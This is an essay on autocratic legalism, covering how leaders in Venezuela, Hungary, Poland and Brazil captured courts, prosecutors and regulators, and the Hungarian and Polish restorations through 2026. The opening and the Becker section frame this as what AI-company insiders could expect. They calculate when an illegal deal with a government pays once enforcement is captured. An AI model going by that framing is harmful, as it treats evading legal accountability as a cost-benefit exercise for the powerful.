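# Autocratic legalism: how elected leaders captured courts, prosecutors and regulators, and what AI insiders could expect from it

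## What autocratic legalism is and why it bears on legal deterrence

Autocratic legalism is an elected leader's use of legal means to remove the checks on his own power. After winning an election, the leader changes who sits on the courts, who runs the prosecution service and what the statutes say, mostly by procedures that the constitution allows. Scholars have studied the practice mainly for its effect on later elections, but it can also weaken legal deterrence. A threat of punishment deters only if someone will carry it out, and when the offender is the leader or one of his friends, that person must be independent of the leader. If the chief prosecutor is hoping for the leader's next favor, a bribery statute can remain unchanged and still deter nobody in the governing circle. Any business ally of the leader, including an executive of a large AI company, can take this into account.

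### Where the term comes from

The term "autocratic legalism" was first used to describe Venezuela. In *Autocratic Legalism in Venezuela*, Corrales (2015) asked how the governments of Hugo Chávez, president from 1999 to 2013, and his successor Nicolás Maduro became steadily more authoritarian while still holding elections. He attributed this to the "use, abuse, and non-use" of law in the service of the executive. All three practices, he argued, disempower "veto players", the people and bodies able to block what the executive wants.

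Use means passing laws that give power to the executive. A telecommunications law of 2000 let the government suspend a private broadcaster's concession if that was "convenient for the interests of the nation". Corrales noticed that laws with such clauses tended to include others that benefited citizens, so the beneficiaries supported the whole law, at least at first. Opponents also had trouble challenging these laws because the legislature had passed them properly. Abuse means enforcing the law unevenly. The government fined independent newspapers and denied them the foreign currency they needed to buy paper, but it forgave the fines and released the currency if a newspaper changed its editorial line. Non-use means leaving the law unenforced or breaking it outright. The ruling party exceeded its limits on campaign spending and airtime without penalty, and Corrales counted more than 45 types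 of irregularity across sixteen elections. Non-use matters most for deterrence, since a spending limit that binds only the opposition doesn't deter the ruling party.

The term spread through the work of Kim Lane Scheppele, a professor at Princeton. In *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy* (2023), she recalls adapting it in a 2018 article to cover other leaders who used law to undermine democracy. She defines autocratic legalism as a leader's use of an electoral mandate, combined with constitutional and legal change, to advance an illiberal program. By "illiberal" she means opposed to a liberal constitution, one that protects individual dignity and liberty and keeps public power limited and accountable. Such opposition can come from the left or the right, and she cites both Chávez on the left and Viktor Orbán of Hungary on the right.

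The two definitions overlap, but an observer would look for different evidence under each. Fabio de Sa e Silva, in *Autocratic Legalism 2.0* (2022), points out that Scheppele put more weight on high-level change, meaning constitutional amendments and major statutes. Anyone can look those up. Corrales's non-use consists of things officials did not do, so it leaves much less of a trace.

### Four institutions and four levers

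Enforcing the law against a powerful person usually depends on several bodies. An independent regulator enforces rules on companies or media. It can investigate them, fine them or withdraw their licenses, and the government cannot freely dismiss its heads. A prosecution service decides whom to charge with a crime. Where only that service can bring criminal cases, there is no trial if it decides not to charge. The courts convict or acquit, and in many countries a judicial council selects, promotes or disciplines the judges so that a minister does not control their careers.

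A constitutional court, or in some countries the supreme court, can annul laws that conflict with the constitution. Even if it never tries an ordinary criminal case, the rest of the legal system depends on it, because it can strike down a law that grants the president's friends immunity or puts prosecutors under a minister's orders. This is one reason some leaders target it first.

A leader needs only to capture a court, prosecution service or regulator, not abolish it. The body is captured once it no longer acts against him or his allies when the law calls for it. He can capture it by controlling who is appointed, who is removed, what the body may decide, and what counts as an offense.

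Appointment is the most familiar method. Parliament can let the governing majority choose judges, council members or regulators in place of a committee that includes the opposition, or it can give new appointees terms that outlast the government. Corrales reports that in Venezuela, Diosdado Cabello, one of the ruling movement's most powerful politicians, took charge of the broadcasting regulator in 2003. In 2007 the regulator refused to renew the license of the television channel RCTV.

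Removal is quicker because the leader doesn't have to wait for vacancies. He can dismiss a prosecutor or cut short a regulator's term, but the neatest method is to lower the retirement age for judges, which applies to all of them without singling anyone out. Hungary did this to remove senior judges, many of whom presided over courts, and Mohamed Morsi's government in Egypt later proposed doing the same.

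A statute can change what a court or regulator may decide without replacing anyone who works there, for example by taking away a class of cases from the court or a class of companies from the regulator. Jacob Zuma, South Africa's president from 2009 to 2018, moved some judicial powers from the civil courts to traditional leaders whom, according to de Sa e Silva, he could handpick.

The fourth lever is the law that all these bodies apply. Governments can widen offenses to catch critics, as Venezuela did in 2005 when it extended the crime of disrespecting officials to cover more of them. They can also narrow an offense, or shorten the time allowed for bringing charges, to let an ally go.

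The levers protect that ally in different ways. Narrowing an offense protects everyone who committed the act, including the government's enemies, and the amendment is public. A loyal prosecutor can protect only allies, by leaving them uncharged on evidence that would lead to charges against others. This selective non-prosecution requires no public act, but it may last only as long as the prosecutor stays in office.

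A leader can also neglect an institution, letting it fail for lack of staff, money or enforcement, which fits none of the four. Scheppele and the legal scholar David Pozen call this "executive underreach". A regulator with full legal powers but no investigators deters about as little as a captured one.

### Why single steps are hard to judge

Almost every step of this kind can have an innocent explanation. Scheppele's best example comes from Turkey and Hungary. The government of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan put judges of its own choosing on the Turkish Constitutional Court while giving the court many more cases to hear. A year later Orbán's government similarly added seats to the Hungarian court and let individuals petition it directly if they believed the state had violated their rights. Such petitions were likely to arrive in large numbers, so the larger caseload could explain the added seats.

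Court-packing means gaining a majority on a court by adding seats, forcing judges out or filling vacancies irregularly. Critics disagreed about whether this reform was court-packing or help that a busy court needed. The wider jurisdiction was a real gain for citizens, and the extra seats followed from it. But the question was settled by who filled those seats, which a summary of the reform as "more judges, more rights" leaves out.

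A government criticized for a rule can usually point to a respectable democracy that has the same one, so comparison with other countries does not always reveal abuse. Germany lets the populations of electoral districts vary by up to 15 percent from the average, which does little harm there because the party-list seats bring parliament into line with the national vote. American politicians draw district lines to suit their own party, but the districts must be nearly equal in population. A government that combines partisan line-drawing with Germany's 15 percent allowance, and leaves out both safeguards, can steal an election using rules taken from working democracies. Scheppele calls a state assembled this way a "Frankenstate", as de Sa e Silva notes.

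She therefore judges leaders by more than a single measure. Under her test, we should suspect an elected leader of autocratic legalism when he mounts a concerted and sustained attack on the institutions whose job is to check him, or on the rules that hold him to account, even if he claims a mandate from the voters. The first sign is legal reform that loosens the constitutional limits on the executive. A leader who attempts such reform and fails still meets the test.

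One weakness of the test is that nobody can call an attack sustained until several steps have happened, and by then the leader may control the court that could have annulled the later ones. The test also depends on a judgment about purpose, because a government that set out to clean up a corrupt judiciary would also mount a sustained, planned attack on it.

### One script or many

Scheppele said that legalistic autocrats often follow a script and borrow tactics from one another. After she spoke on the subject in Washington in 2019, scholars from Brazil, India and South Africa founded the Project on Autocratic Legalism to test her main assumptions in their own countries, where those assumptions fit only imperfectly.

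Jair Bolsonaro, president of Brazil from 2019 to 2022, had no reliable majority in Congress for much of his term and could not pass a major reform to entrench himself. He instead used decrees, put unfit people in charge of agencies and pardoned allies. He also appointed a loyalist as chief federal prosecutor, following every formal step. De Sa e Silva writes that Bolsonaro secured the man's loyalty by promising him a seat on the Supreme Court. Only the chief prosecutor can pursue criminal cases involving the president, so this one lawful appointment gave Bolsonaro much of the protection that other leaders had to remake a judiciary to get.

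In India, Narendra Modi's government benefited when the Speaker of the lower house, who came from Modi's party, declined to recognize anyone as leader of the opposition. The leader of the opposition helps fill several oversight posts, so the posts stayed vacant and the bodies stopped functioning. The attorney general defended the Speaker on the ground that no law required him to recognize a leader when no opposition party held a tenth of the seats, or 55. In South Africa, Zuma corrupted or damaged the national prosecuting authority, the revenue service and the police. According to the country study, the aim was enrichment at the state's expense.

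None of this needed a new constitution. The Project on Autocratic Legalism concludes that the forms vary with each country's institutional weaknesses and history, which suggests that autocrats don't all follow a single script. De Sa e Silva would add to the list of tactics both legal changes at the middle and lower levels, such as executive orders, and maneuvers in the gaps of existing law. *The Dark Side of Legalism* (Holgado and Urribarri, 2024), a study of Argentina, Ecuador and Venezuela, likewise lists executive decrees alongside constitutional amendments as tools autocrats use.

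Scheppele's 2018 article already acknowledged that the cases differ in speed and in end point. Chávez, Orbán and Rafael Correa of Ecuador replaced their countries' constitutions soon after taking office, whereas Erdoğan and Vladimir Putin governed for years before their structural plans became clear. Correa later failed to extend his time in power, accepted the defeat and let an election go ahead. In her reply to the project, Scheppele also conceded that her first account may have concentrated too much on formal legal change and too little on the weaknesses that leaders inherit.

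She still held that a leader who means to stay in power for a long time needs law to secure his position. She observed in 2023 that, of the five leaders in the project's studies, only Orbán and Modi were still in office, and that Orbán had used formal law at every step. But Donald Trump, whom she counted among the defeated, returned to the presidency in January 2025, and Orbán lost power in April 2026 under the constitution that his own party had written. Five leaders are too few to settle the point anyway. For someone weighing the risk of prosecution, the Brazilian case is the most instructive, because protection there came from one appointment in a country whose constitution had hardly changed.

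### The expected sanction

Economists can express compactly what such an appointment is worth. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) looked for the best public policy against illegal behavior. The public can decide the size and form of the punishment and how much to spend on police and courts, which helps determine the probability that an offender is caught and convicted. Becker assumed that offenders make choices as other people do, so a person commits an offense if the utility he expects from it exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources in some other way.

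Suppose that an offense brings in Y, that the probability of conviction is p, and that the punishment is equivalent to losing a sum f. The expected utility of the offense is then

EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

where U measures how much the person values a given sum. For someone indifferent to risk, U is simply the money, and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. The product pf is the expected sanction: the probability of being punished multiplied by the severity of the punishment. Compared with doing nothing, the offense pays when Y is larger than pf.

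A hypothetical executive would gain $10 million from an illegal deal with the government and would lose the equivalent of $40 million if convicted, counting fines, lost earnings and prison.

- Independent enforcement: 0.50 × $40 million = $20 million, so he stays out.
- Captured enforcement: 0.05 × $40 million = $2 million, so he goes ahead.

Capture changes p but leaves the statute and the penalty the same. A pardon instead changes f, by cancelling the punishment. p is the product of the chances that someone detects the offense, that a prosecutor charges it and that a court convicts. If each chance is 80 percent, p is about 0.51. If only the prosecutor's figure drops to 8 percent, p falls to about 0.05, even though the investigators and judges are as honest as before.

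In Becker's framework, a legislature can make up for a low probability of punishment with a heavier penalty. In the example, the penalty would have to rise from $40 million to more than $200 million to deter the executive, and if p were zero, no penalty would be enough. But the government that would have to raise the penalty is the same one whose ally benefits. Becker also reports a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to changes in the probability of punishment than to changes in its severity, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained why. If they are right, capture, which lowers the probability of punishment, weakens deterrence more than a comparable cut in the penalty would.

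However, p should reflect the chance of conviction over the whole limitation period, the time after an offense within which a prosecutor must bring charges. The executive therefore can't estimate it reliably from the current prosecutor's behavior alone. If the period is ten years and the leader may be gone in four, most of the risk falls under a future government.

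## Hungary: a two-thirds majority rewrites the checks, 2010 to 2026

How much a future government can undo depends partly on how hard the leader has made it to change his laws and remove his appointees. Viktor Orbán was able to make it very hard because in 2010 his party, Fidesz, won 68 percent of the seats in the Hungarian parliament with 53 percent of the vote. The parliament has one chamber and could amend the constitution by a single two-thirds vote. Fidesz could therefore pass any law, and if the Constitutional Court annulled one, the party could rewrite the constitution on which the Court had relied.

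### The Constitutional Court and the new constitution

Even with the power to change the constitution, Orbán made the Court one of his first targets, and capturing it took him about three years. Amending the constitution after every lost case would have been slow and conspicuous. A friendly court could uphold the government's laws, and the government could point to its rulings when critics abroad objected.

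Fidesz first changed how Constitutional Court judges were nominated. Until then, each party in parliament had one seat on the nominating committee, so a government needed some opposition support to fill a vacancy. The new rule distributed seats by party strength, which let Fidesz nominate and elect judges alone. Fidesz also removed most budget and tax laws from the Court's jurisdiction, so a tax that spared a friendly company or penalized a hostile one was largely safe from constitutional challenge. In 2011 parliament enlarged the Court to 15 judges, and the new nomination rule let Fidesz choose the additional ones. Critics found the enlargement hard to classify because it came with a right of individual petition.

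In the same year, Fidesz adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, with the support of no other party. Orbán's majority then passed a series of related laws that only two thirds of parliament could change. *The Rule of Law Writ Large* (Scheppele, 2025) explains that Fidesz could then lose an election and still block almost every significant change, as long as it kept one third of the seats. In late 2021, Hungarian legal scholars publicly asked for ideas on what a new government could do if it won only a simple majority. Fidesz won again in 2022, so no new government needed to try them.

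Another of Orbán's rules limited the Court's power over constitutional amendments. According to *Demokratisch bedenklich*, an essay in the German magazine *Cicero*, the Court may annul an amendment only if parliament broke the procedure for adopting it, and may not examine the content. The Court therefore could not strike down anything that two thirds of parliament wrote into the constitution by the correct procedure, whoever sat on it.

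### The ordinary courts and the regulators

Fidesz also needed influence over the ordinary courts, because they, not the Constitutional Court, try bribery cases. In 2011 it lowered the retirement age for judges to 62, which removed more than 200 of them. Judges rose to leadership posts by seniority, so nearly half of the lower-court presidencies fell vacant. Parliament gave a new National Office for the Judiciary the power to fill important court posts, and elected the head of the office by a two-thirds vote. Court presidents had influence over the work and careers of the judges who stayed, so the government did not have to replace every judge.

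András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, publicly criticized these changes. The new constitution renamed his court the Kúria, and Fidesz used the reorganization to remove him at the end of 2011, more than three years before his term was due to end.

In 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union, which decides whether member states comply with EU law, found that Hungary's lower retirement age was unlawful age discrimination. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights, where individuals can bring complaints against states, found that Hungary had violated Baka's freedom of expression and his right to go to court.

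Neither ruling restored anyone to a court presidency. The EU case was about the age rule, so Hungary could comply by changing the rule and offering the judges compensation or a return to the bench, though other people already held the senior posts. Baka won damages, but the judgment came a year after his original term would have ended. A judge considering whether to oppose the government could expect, at best, money and a late ruling in their favour.

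Fidesz was inconsistent about age limits for judges. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) reports that in 2013 the government lifted the limit for constitutional judges so that five whom it favored could stay.

Orbán's early laws also weakened the independence of the bodies that oversaw the media, taxes and elections. He replaced opposition figures and neutral experts with loyalists, and gave the loyalists longer terms so that they would still be in office after a change of government. The legal scholar Sadurski (2026) writes in *Special Feature* that Fidesz gained complete control of the public media and broad control of commercial outlets.

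### How Fidesz lost its blocking minority

On 12 April 2026 Tisza, a center-right party led by the former Fidesz member Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, according to ČT24's *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky*, a review of the government's first six months. Amending the constitution takes 133 votes, so the other parties, with 58 seats in total, could not block an amendment on their own.

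The electoral system contributed a lot to this. Tisza won 70 percent of the seats with 54 percent of the vote, and Sadurski points out that Fidesz won 67.8 percent of the seats with the same vote share in 2022. Fidesz had protected its laws with a two-thirds requirement while keeping an electoral system that could give two thirds of parliament to any party with a clear lead. Its laws were therefore protected only as long as Fidesz held that lead. Its business allies had been relying on the same lead, perhaps without noticing it.

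Tisza used its majority within about two months, passing the 16th Amendment in June by 135 votes to 50, with six abstentions (Bayer 2026, *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn*). The amendment bars anyone who has been prime minister for a total of eight years from holding the office again. Orbán had served for 20. The rule also applies to Magyar, but it counts terms back to 1990. *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026), a critique in Magyar Nemzet, a newspaper close to Fidesz, notes that Orbán is the only person it currently excludes.

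The 17th Amendment was much broader. The government published it on 22 June and gave the public five days to comment. Parliament adopted it on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz and its Christian Democratic partner absent, according to Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*. One sentence in it ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom a Fidesz parliament had elected in 2024 and who had refused to resign. Sulyok signed the amendment because he saw no legal way to stop it, and left office on 19 July.

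The amendment also set an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges. Four of the 15 had to leave on 1 September, including the Court's president, Péter Polt, who had been chief prosecutor for most of Orbán's time in power. A fifth judge, Csaba Hende, had already lost his seat in July. Origo, another outlet that leans toward Fidesz, explains why in *Reformtervek, átalakulás és a Sólyom László által megteremtett joggyakorlat* (2026). The amendment bars anyone who has spent 12 years in parliament from standing again, and constitutional judges must be eligible for parliament. Hende had been a member for more than 12 years. A sixth judge, Ágnes Czine, was due to reach the age limit in November.

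Other provisions limited the government's own power. They restored the Court's jurisdiction over budget and tax laws and let judges initiate the removal of the heads of the National Office for the Judiciary and the Kúria. They also reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds vote, so the next government will find it easier to change the laws Tisza leaves in place.

In August the Constitutional Court rejected all three of Fidesz's complaints against the amendment because it had no power to decide the matter, according to Novinky.cz's *Ústavní soud dal Magyarovi zelenou, když odmítl stížnosti Orbánovy strany* (2026). Most of the judges were still from Orbán's years in power, since the four older ones did not leave until September. But Orbán's majority had confined the Court to checking procedure, a rule that protected Magyar's amendment as it had Orbán's own.

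### The Court in late 2026

Tisza chose Hende's successor, Pál Sonnevend, on 27 July. Croatian broadcaster HRT's *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026) says that critics compared the hurried procedure with Orbán's methods. Sonnevend later became the Court's president. Parliament elected five more judges on 15 September, each by 137 votes to 6. Fidesz boycotted the vote, and none of the five candidates proposed by the far-right Mi Hazánk won a seat.

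Tisza had now filled six places without needing a vote from any other party, much as Fidesz had done. But Infobae's *El Parlamento de Hungría elige 5 nuevos miembros independientes* (2026), a report from the Spanish agency EFE, says local analysts considered all five new members independent. One of the new judges, Miklós Ligeti, had been legal director of the Hungarian branch of Transparency International, which campaigns against corruption. EFE also expects five more judges to reach 70 by 2028, leaving only five from Orbán's time.

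On 3 December the Court ruled against the government, striking down several provisions of a law that Parliament had passed in 26 hours to strengthen state control over investment funds and companies connected with public money. The new president of the republic had asked the Court to review the law before it took effect. Origo's *A kapkodás miatt kaszálta el a vagyonvédelmi törvényt az Alkotmánybíróság* (2026) reports that the Court accepted the law's purpose but rejected these provisions partly because they also covered funds in which the state had no majority and restricted the property rights of minority investors. Magyar replied that oligarchs were lobbying everywhere and that his government would settle the matter within days, as Balaton Zeitung's *Magyar* reported.

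The judgment is good evidence that Tisza had not captured the Court, but it is only one case, and the government could still pass a narrower law with the same aim. A bill from November could also make the Court more cautious. It would delete the guarantee that the Court's budget will not fall below the previous year's amount, according to Infostart's *Fontos védőhálót veszíthet el az Alkotmánybíróság* (2026). The judges' salaries have separate protection, but parliament could then cut the rest of the budget.

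The European Union was fairly satisfied. Michael McGrath, the EU justice commissioner, told the European Parliament on 24 November that he knew of no reports of undue pressure on judges since May, though he still wanted more transparency in how the lower courts assign cases. Vallach also reports in *McGrath* that the EU's member governments had lifted their rule-of-law measures against Hungary on 13 October.

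### Does restoration by the same methods repeat the offense?

Fidesz argues that Magyar is doing what he accused Orbán of doing. In Infostart's *Hidvéghi Balázs* (2026), the Fidesz politician Balázs Hidvéghi calls the changes personal, retroactive and vengeful. He says parliament could have impeached Sulyok if Sulyok had broken the constitution, and that it chose an amendment because it had no case. Fidesz gave a legal analysis to the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. Origo's *Súlyos alkotmányossági aggályokat fogalmazott meg a Fidesz a Tisza-kormány intézkedései miatt* (2026) reports that the party also objected to the broad powers of a new asset recovery office and the limited remedies against its decisions.

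Fidesz did the same things itself for 16 years, but Human Rights Watch, which wants Orbán's changes reversed, made much the same objection about impeachment. It also thought the age limit resembled the one Fidesz had imposed in 2011. The Constitutional Court would have conducted any impeachment, and most of its judges owed their seats to Fidesz. That gave Tisza an understandable reason to avoid impeachment, but any government with enough seats can say it distrusts the court.

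The two sets of changes are similar in method but differ in some of their effects:

| Subject | Fidesz, from 2010 | Tisza, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits | Cut to 62 for ordinary judges; later lifted for constitutional judges | Set at 70 for constitutional judges |
| Early removals | President of the Supreme Court | President of the republic; president and other judges of the Constitutional Court |
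| Review of budget and tax laws | Mostly removed | Restored |
| Two-thirds laws | Greatly expanded | Reduced |
| Choice of constitutional judges | Governing party alone | Governing party alone |

The age limit has the best defense, because Hungary had one before Fidesz lifted it and Tisza can say it is restoring the old rule. But in Balaton Zeitung's *Gajdos*, the Tisza minister László Gajdos makes that harder to believe by celebrating the limit as the end of Polt's mandate and saying that Polt will soon have to answer for his conduct. When a minister presents a general rule as a way to target one man, it looks a lot like the retirement law of 2011.

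The 12-year limit for members of parliament is harder to defend, because independent courts and honest prosecutors don't depend on it and it weakens the party most likely to replace the government. Cicero calculates that it will prevent 22 of the 44 Fidesz members from standing in 2030. All 141 Tisza members are newcomers and can stand again. Gergely Gulyás resigned as leader of the Fidesz group in protest and said the opposition needed a leader who could legally run against Magyar.

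Supporters of the removals answer that leaving Orbán's appointees in place would have let him keep much of his power after losing the election. Jakub Jaraczewski of Democracy Reporting International worries that Magyar is moving too fast, but in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (2026) he still calls the dismissals of Sulyok and Polt "perilous but necessary". According to Digi24, András Baka, the Supreme Court president whom Fidesz removed before his term ended, also considered Magyar's approach justified if it led to a new constitutional order.

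Scheppele had worked on this problem before Tisza became a serious rival to Orbán. She argued that, where European law required it, an opposition that won only a simple majority could break national laws that an autocrat had written. She calls this "asymmetric rupture". She expected the autocrat's supporters to call it tit for tat, and answered that the new government would be following standards that Hungary had accepted before Orbán and that neither party could rewrite.

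Magyar had two thirds of parliament and did not need to break national law, but her standard is still useful for judging what he did. Restoring the Court's jurisdiction fits it well. The early removals fit it less well, because the European rulings on the retirement age and on Baka went against Hungary for cutting judges' careers short. These cases differ in that Polt was leaving at 70, not 62, and Sulyok was a head of state, but a government that promises to follow European law should still be able to explain why those rulings do not apply.

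The European Commission says it will judge the 17th Amendment as part of the wider reform, according to Népszava's *Az Európai Bizottság figyeli Magyarország tevékenységét a jogállamiság helyreállítására*. This is sensible because single steps are hard to interpret on their own, but it can also lead the Commission to excuse a bad step because the government's general direction is good. Sadurski describes Magyar as fighting fire with fire and leaves open whether this is a good sign for Hungarian democracy.

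Sulyok had asked the Venice Commission for an opinion on 29 May. Népszava's *A Velencei Bizottság a korábban jelzett sürgős helyett csak rendes eljárási menetben* (2026) reported on 13 July, the day of the vote, that the commission had moved his request from its urgent procedure to the ordinary one. The commission was due to consider it on 11 and 12 December, almost five months after he left office, and its opinions are not binding. Baka had also lost his post long before the European Court of Human Rights ruled on his case.

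Magyar's government says the 17th Amendment is a temporary measure until Hungary has a new constitution. On 4 December, 444's *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt* (2026) reported on a bill to begin the process of creating one, which Magyar expects to take about a year. A 40-person body would help the government prepare the text. The governing party would name ten members and the opposition groups in parliament six. Most of the rest would come from civil society, the law faculties and parties outside parliament. Tisza has enough votes to adopt a constitution over Fidesz's objections, as Fidesz did over everyone else's in 2011, but this time the government has promised a referendum.

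## Poland: capture without the power to amend the constitution

Neither of Poland's last two governments could rewrite the constitution as Fidesz and Tisza did in Hungary. The national-conservative Law and Justice party (PiS) won an outright majority in October 2015. President Andrzej Duda was an ally, so PiS could pass any ordinary law, but it lacked the votes to amend the constitution. It therefore had to capture the Constitutional Tribunal, the 15-judge court that reviews laws, while the constitution still protected the court. PiS broke or stretched rules that Orbán would have replaced, which gave Polish and European judges specific violations to cite.

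### Five seats on the Tribunal

The outgoing parliament's majority, led by the centrist Civic Platform, gave PiS an opening by electing five judges in its last weeks, two of them for seats that would not fall vacant until December, when a new parliament would be sitting. Duda refused to swear in any of the five. The new parliament elected five judges of its own, and Duda swore in four of them during the night before the Tribunal was due to rule on the dispute. On 3 December 2015 the Tribunal held that three of the earlier elections were valid, so only two of PiS's five judges could have been validly elected.

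PiS rejected the ruling, arguing that its predecessors had tried to keep their influence after losing an election and that the Tribunal had exceeded its jurisdiction (Szczerbiak, 2026, *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*). The first complaint was fair for two of the seats, but the ruling had already given PiS those two. The other three had fallen vacant while the old parliament was still in office. Poles call the PiS judges who took those three seats *dublerzy*, or understudies.

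Andrzej Rzepliński, the Tribunal's president, would not let the judges PiS had elected to already filled seats hear cases. In late December parliament passed a law under which the Tribunal generally needed 13 judges to hear a case and a two-thirds majority to annul a law. It also had to take cases in the order they arrived, so challenges to new PiS laws would wait behind older cases. Rzepliński recognized only 12 judges, so to follow the new law he would have to seat one of the disputed judges or stop hearing most cases.

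In March 2016 the Tribunal relied directly on the constitution instead of following the new procedure, and annulled the law. Tribunal judgments take effect only when published in the official journal, and the government refused to publish this one. It refused again that summer, after the Tribunal rejected parts of a second procedural law. Rzepliński's term ended in December 2016, and Duda replaced him with Julia Przyłębska, one of the PiS nominees. Capturing the court took PiS about 13 months, compared with three years for Fidesz.

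The Tribunal was useful to PiS afterwards. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Crisis in Poland* cites the Tribunal's near-complete ban on abortion in 2020 and its 2021 judgment questioning the primacy of EU law.

### The judicial council and the Supreme Court

PiS took longer to capture the ordinary courts. In the summer of 2017 it passed three bills on the judiciary, large protests followed, and Duda vetoed two of them. He signed the third, which gave the justice minister, who was also the prosecutor general, six months in which he could dismiss the presidents of lower courts. In December Duda signed new versions of the two bills he had vetoed, so the protests had delayed PiS by about five months.

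One of these laws changed the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges for appointment and promotion. Wprost's *Przełomowa zapowiedź nowego szefa KRS* explains that the law let parliament choose the council's 15 judicial members, whom judges had previously chosen. The European network of such councils suspended the Polish one in 2018 and expelled it in 2021. The council still nominated judges, and they continued to decide cases.

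The other law lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which threatened to force out more than a third of them, including the court's president. It also created two new chambers, whose judges the altered council nominated. The Disciplinary Chamber could suspend judges. The Chamber of Extraordinary Review and Public Affairs could overturn judgments that were already final.

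Former president Lech Wałęsa lost a case through that second power. In 2011 he had won a ruling ordering a former associate to apologize for accusing him of collaborating with the communist secret services. Years later the prosecutor general, Zbigniew Ziobro, took the case to the new chamber, which overturned the ruling, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Wyrok w sprawie Wałęsy punktem wyjścia* (2026). After that, a litigant with a friend in Ziobro's office could hope to reopen a case even after a final judgment against him.

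Judges' associations such as Iustitia campaigned against the changes, and some judges questioned their new colleagues' status in court. In 2019 Paweł Juszczyszyn, a judge in Olsztyn, relied on an EU Court of Justice ruling to demand the names of the people who had endorsed candidates for the new council. The Disciplinary Chamber suspended him for more than two years.

### What the European courts achieved

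The EU Court of Justice acted faster on Poland's Supreme Court than it had on Hungary's retirement law. In October 2018, before its final judgment, it ordered Poland to let the judges over 65 return to work. PiS changed the law within weeks. The Supreme Court's president kept her post, unlike the court presidents in Hungary.

The Disciplinary Chamber was harder to remove. PiS kept it running after the EU Court ordered its work suspended, and in October 2021 the Court imposed a fine of €1 million a day. The fine led parliament to replace the chamber in 2022, but the method of appointment that had made it suspect stayed in place. The Court later halved the daily fine, but by mid-2023 the total had passed €500 million. Harper (2026), in *Polish president makes key Supreme Court appointment as judicial dispute persists*, notes that many judges of the replacement chamber were also appointed through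 the altered council. In July 2026 Karol Nawrocki, who succeeded Duda as president in 2025 and also has PiS's support, made one of them its head.

The European Court of Human Rights could threaten Poland with far less money. In 2023 it awarded Wałęsa €30,000, held that the faults in Poland's judicial appointments were systemic, and told Poland to correct them. It put similar cases on hold until 23 November 2026, when about 1,600 were pending, the court announced in *End of adjournment in Polish “rule-of-law” cases* (2026). Waldemar Żurek, the current justice minister, estimates in Adevărul's *„Ne confruntăm, așadar, cu un adevărat Armaghedon”* that compensation could exceed €12 million. The EU fine, at its original rate, reached that sum in 12 days.

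### Why the 2023 election did not undo the changes

Donald Tusk's centrist coalition took office in December 2023. Like PiS, it could not amend the constitution, but unlike PiS, it had no friendly president. Overriding a veto takes three fifths of parliament, which the coalition doesn't have, according to Antena 3's *Președintele Nawrocki respinge prin veto o reformă a magistraturii* (2026). Duda blocked an early bill on the judicial council by sending it to the Tribunal instead of signing it. His successor, Nawrocki, vetoed another in February 2026, calling it unconstitutional and saying it would leave the courts in the hands of an interest group.

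When the council members' terms ended in May 2026, the coalition used PiS's law to replace them. Parliament elected 15 new judges to the council, 13 of them put forward by coalition parties, as Rzeczpospolita's *143 uchwały w 100 dni* (2026) reports. Iustitia and another judges' association had assessed some of the candidates favorably. Consulting judges was an improvement, but the law didn't require it, so a future PiS majority could fill all 15 seats without asking any judge.

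A new council also doesn't settle the status of the thousands of judges the old one nominated. Removing them all would disrupt the courts and end the careers of many people who had merely applied for a job. If they stay, people who lose before them have grounds to complain to the European Court of Human Rights, and Żurek warns that every further case these judges hear can produce another claim. A bill on their status has been with Nawrocki since 9 November. Żurek says it would meet the European court's main concerns, but he fears another veto.

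Żurek, who is also prosecutor general, has meanwhile tried to make some of these judges pay. Rzeczpospolita's *Czas, który Polska dostała na zmiany, minął* (2026) mentions that he signed six demands for payment to several Supreme Court judges. The demands are recourse claims, which the state uses to recover compensation from the officials responsible for it. They give future judges a reason to refuse an irregular appointment, but also give sitting judges a reason to fear displeasing a prosecutor general.

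### Two leaderships at the Tribunal

Tusk's government at first refused to publish the Tribunal's rulings, much as PiS had in 2016, and the coalition left vacancies unfilled. By early 2026 only nine judges remained, all from PiS's years in power, while a full bench needs at least 11, according to Infostart's *Alkotmányos káosz fenyeget Lengyelországban* (2026). In March parliament elected six more.

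Nawrocki swore in two of the six judges. Anews' *Poland heads for constitutional crisis as gov’t bypasses president on judge swearing-in* (2026) reports his office's argument that two were enough for the Tribunal to sit as a full bench. They would have given it exactly the 11 judges a full bench needs, nine of them from the PiS years. The other four took their oaths in parliament on 9 April. Bogdan Święczkowski, a former senior prosecutor close to PiS who had led the Tribunal since 2024, would not let them hear cases.

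By September, parliament had elected two more judges. One was Maciej Berek, a former minister under Tusk, and Nawrocki refused his oath as well. Five of the eight new judges had now been elected without the president accepting their oaths, like the three whom Duda kept out in 2015. UA.News' *Maciej Berek takes oath in Sejm without Karol Nawrocki* reports that in October the Venice Commission said the president must accept such oaths urgently. If he refuses, the commission said, a judge may take the oath without him, as long as it is addressed and delivered to him. In UA.News' *Nawrocki says judges take office after oath before president*, Nawrocki replies that nobody becomes a judge without swearing the oath in his presence, and that the constitution does not refer to the opinions of foreign commissions.

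On 30 October the new judges entered the Tribunal, protected by state guards. Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, one of the five new judges, claimed the leadership as the most senior judge and suspended Święczkowski and his deputy for a month. Nawrocki cut short a trip to Senegal and went to the building in the early hours, and PiS called the judges' actions a coup.

Korwin-Piotrowska then convened the Tribunal's general assembly, which needs a quorum of two thirds of the 15 judges, or ten. Only the eight new judges came. Szczerbiak explains that her supporters reached a quorum by leaving out the two suspended men and the last remaining understudy, which reduced the total to 12 and the quorum to eight.

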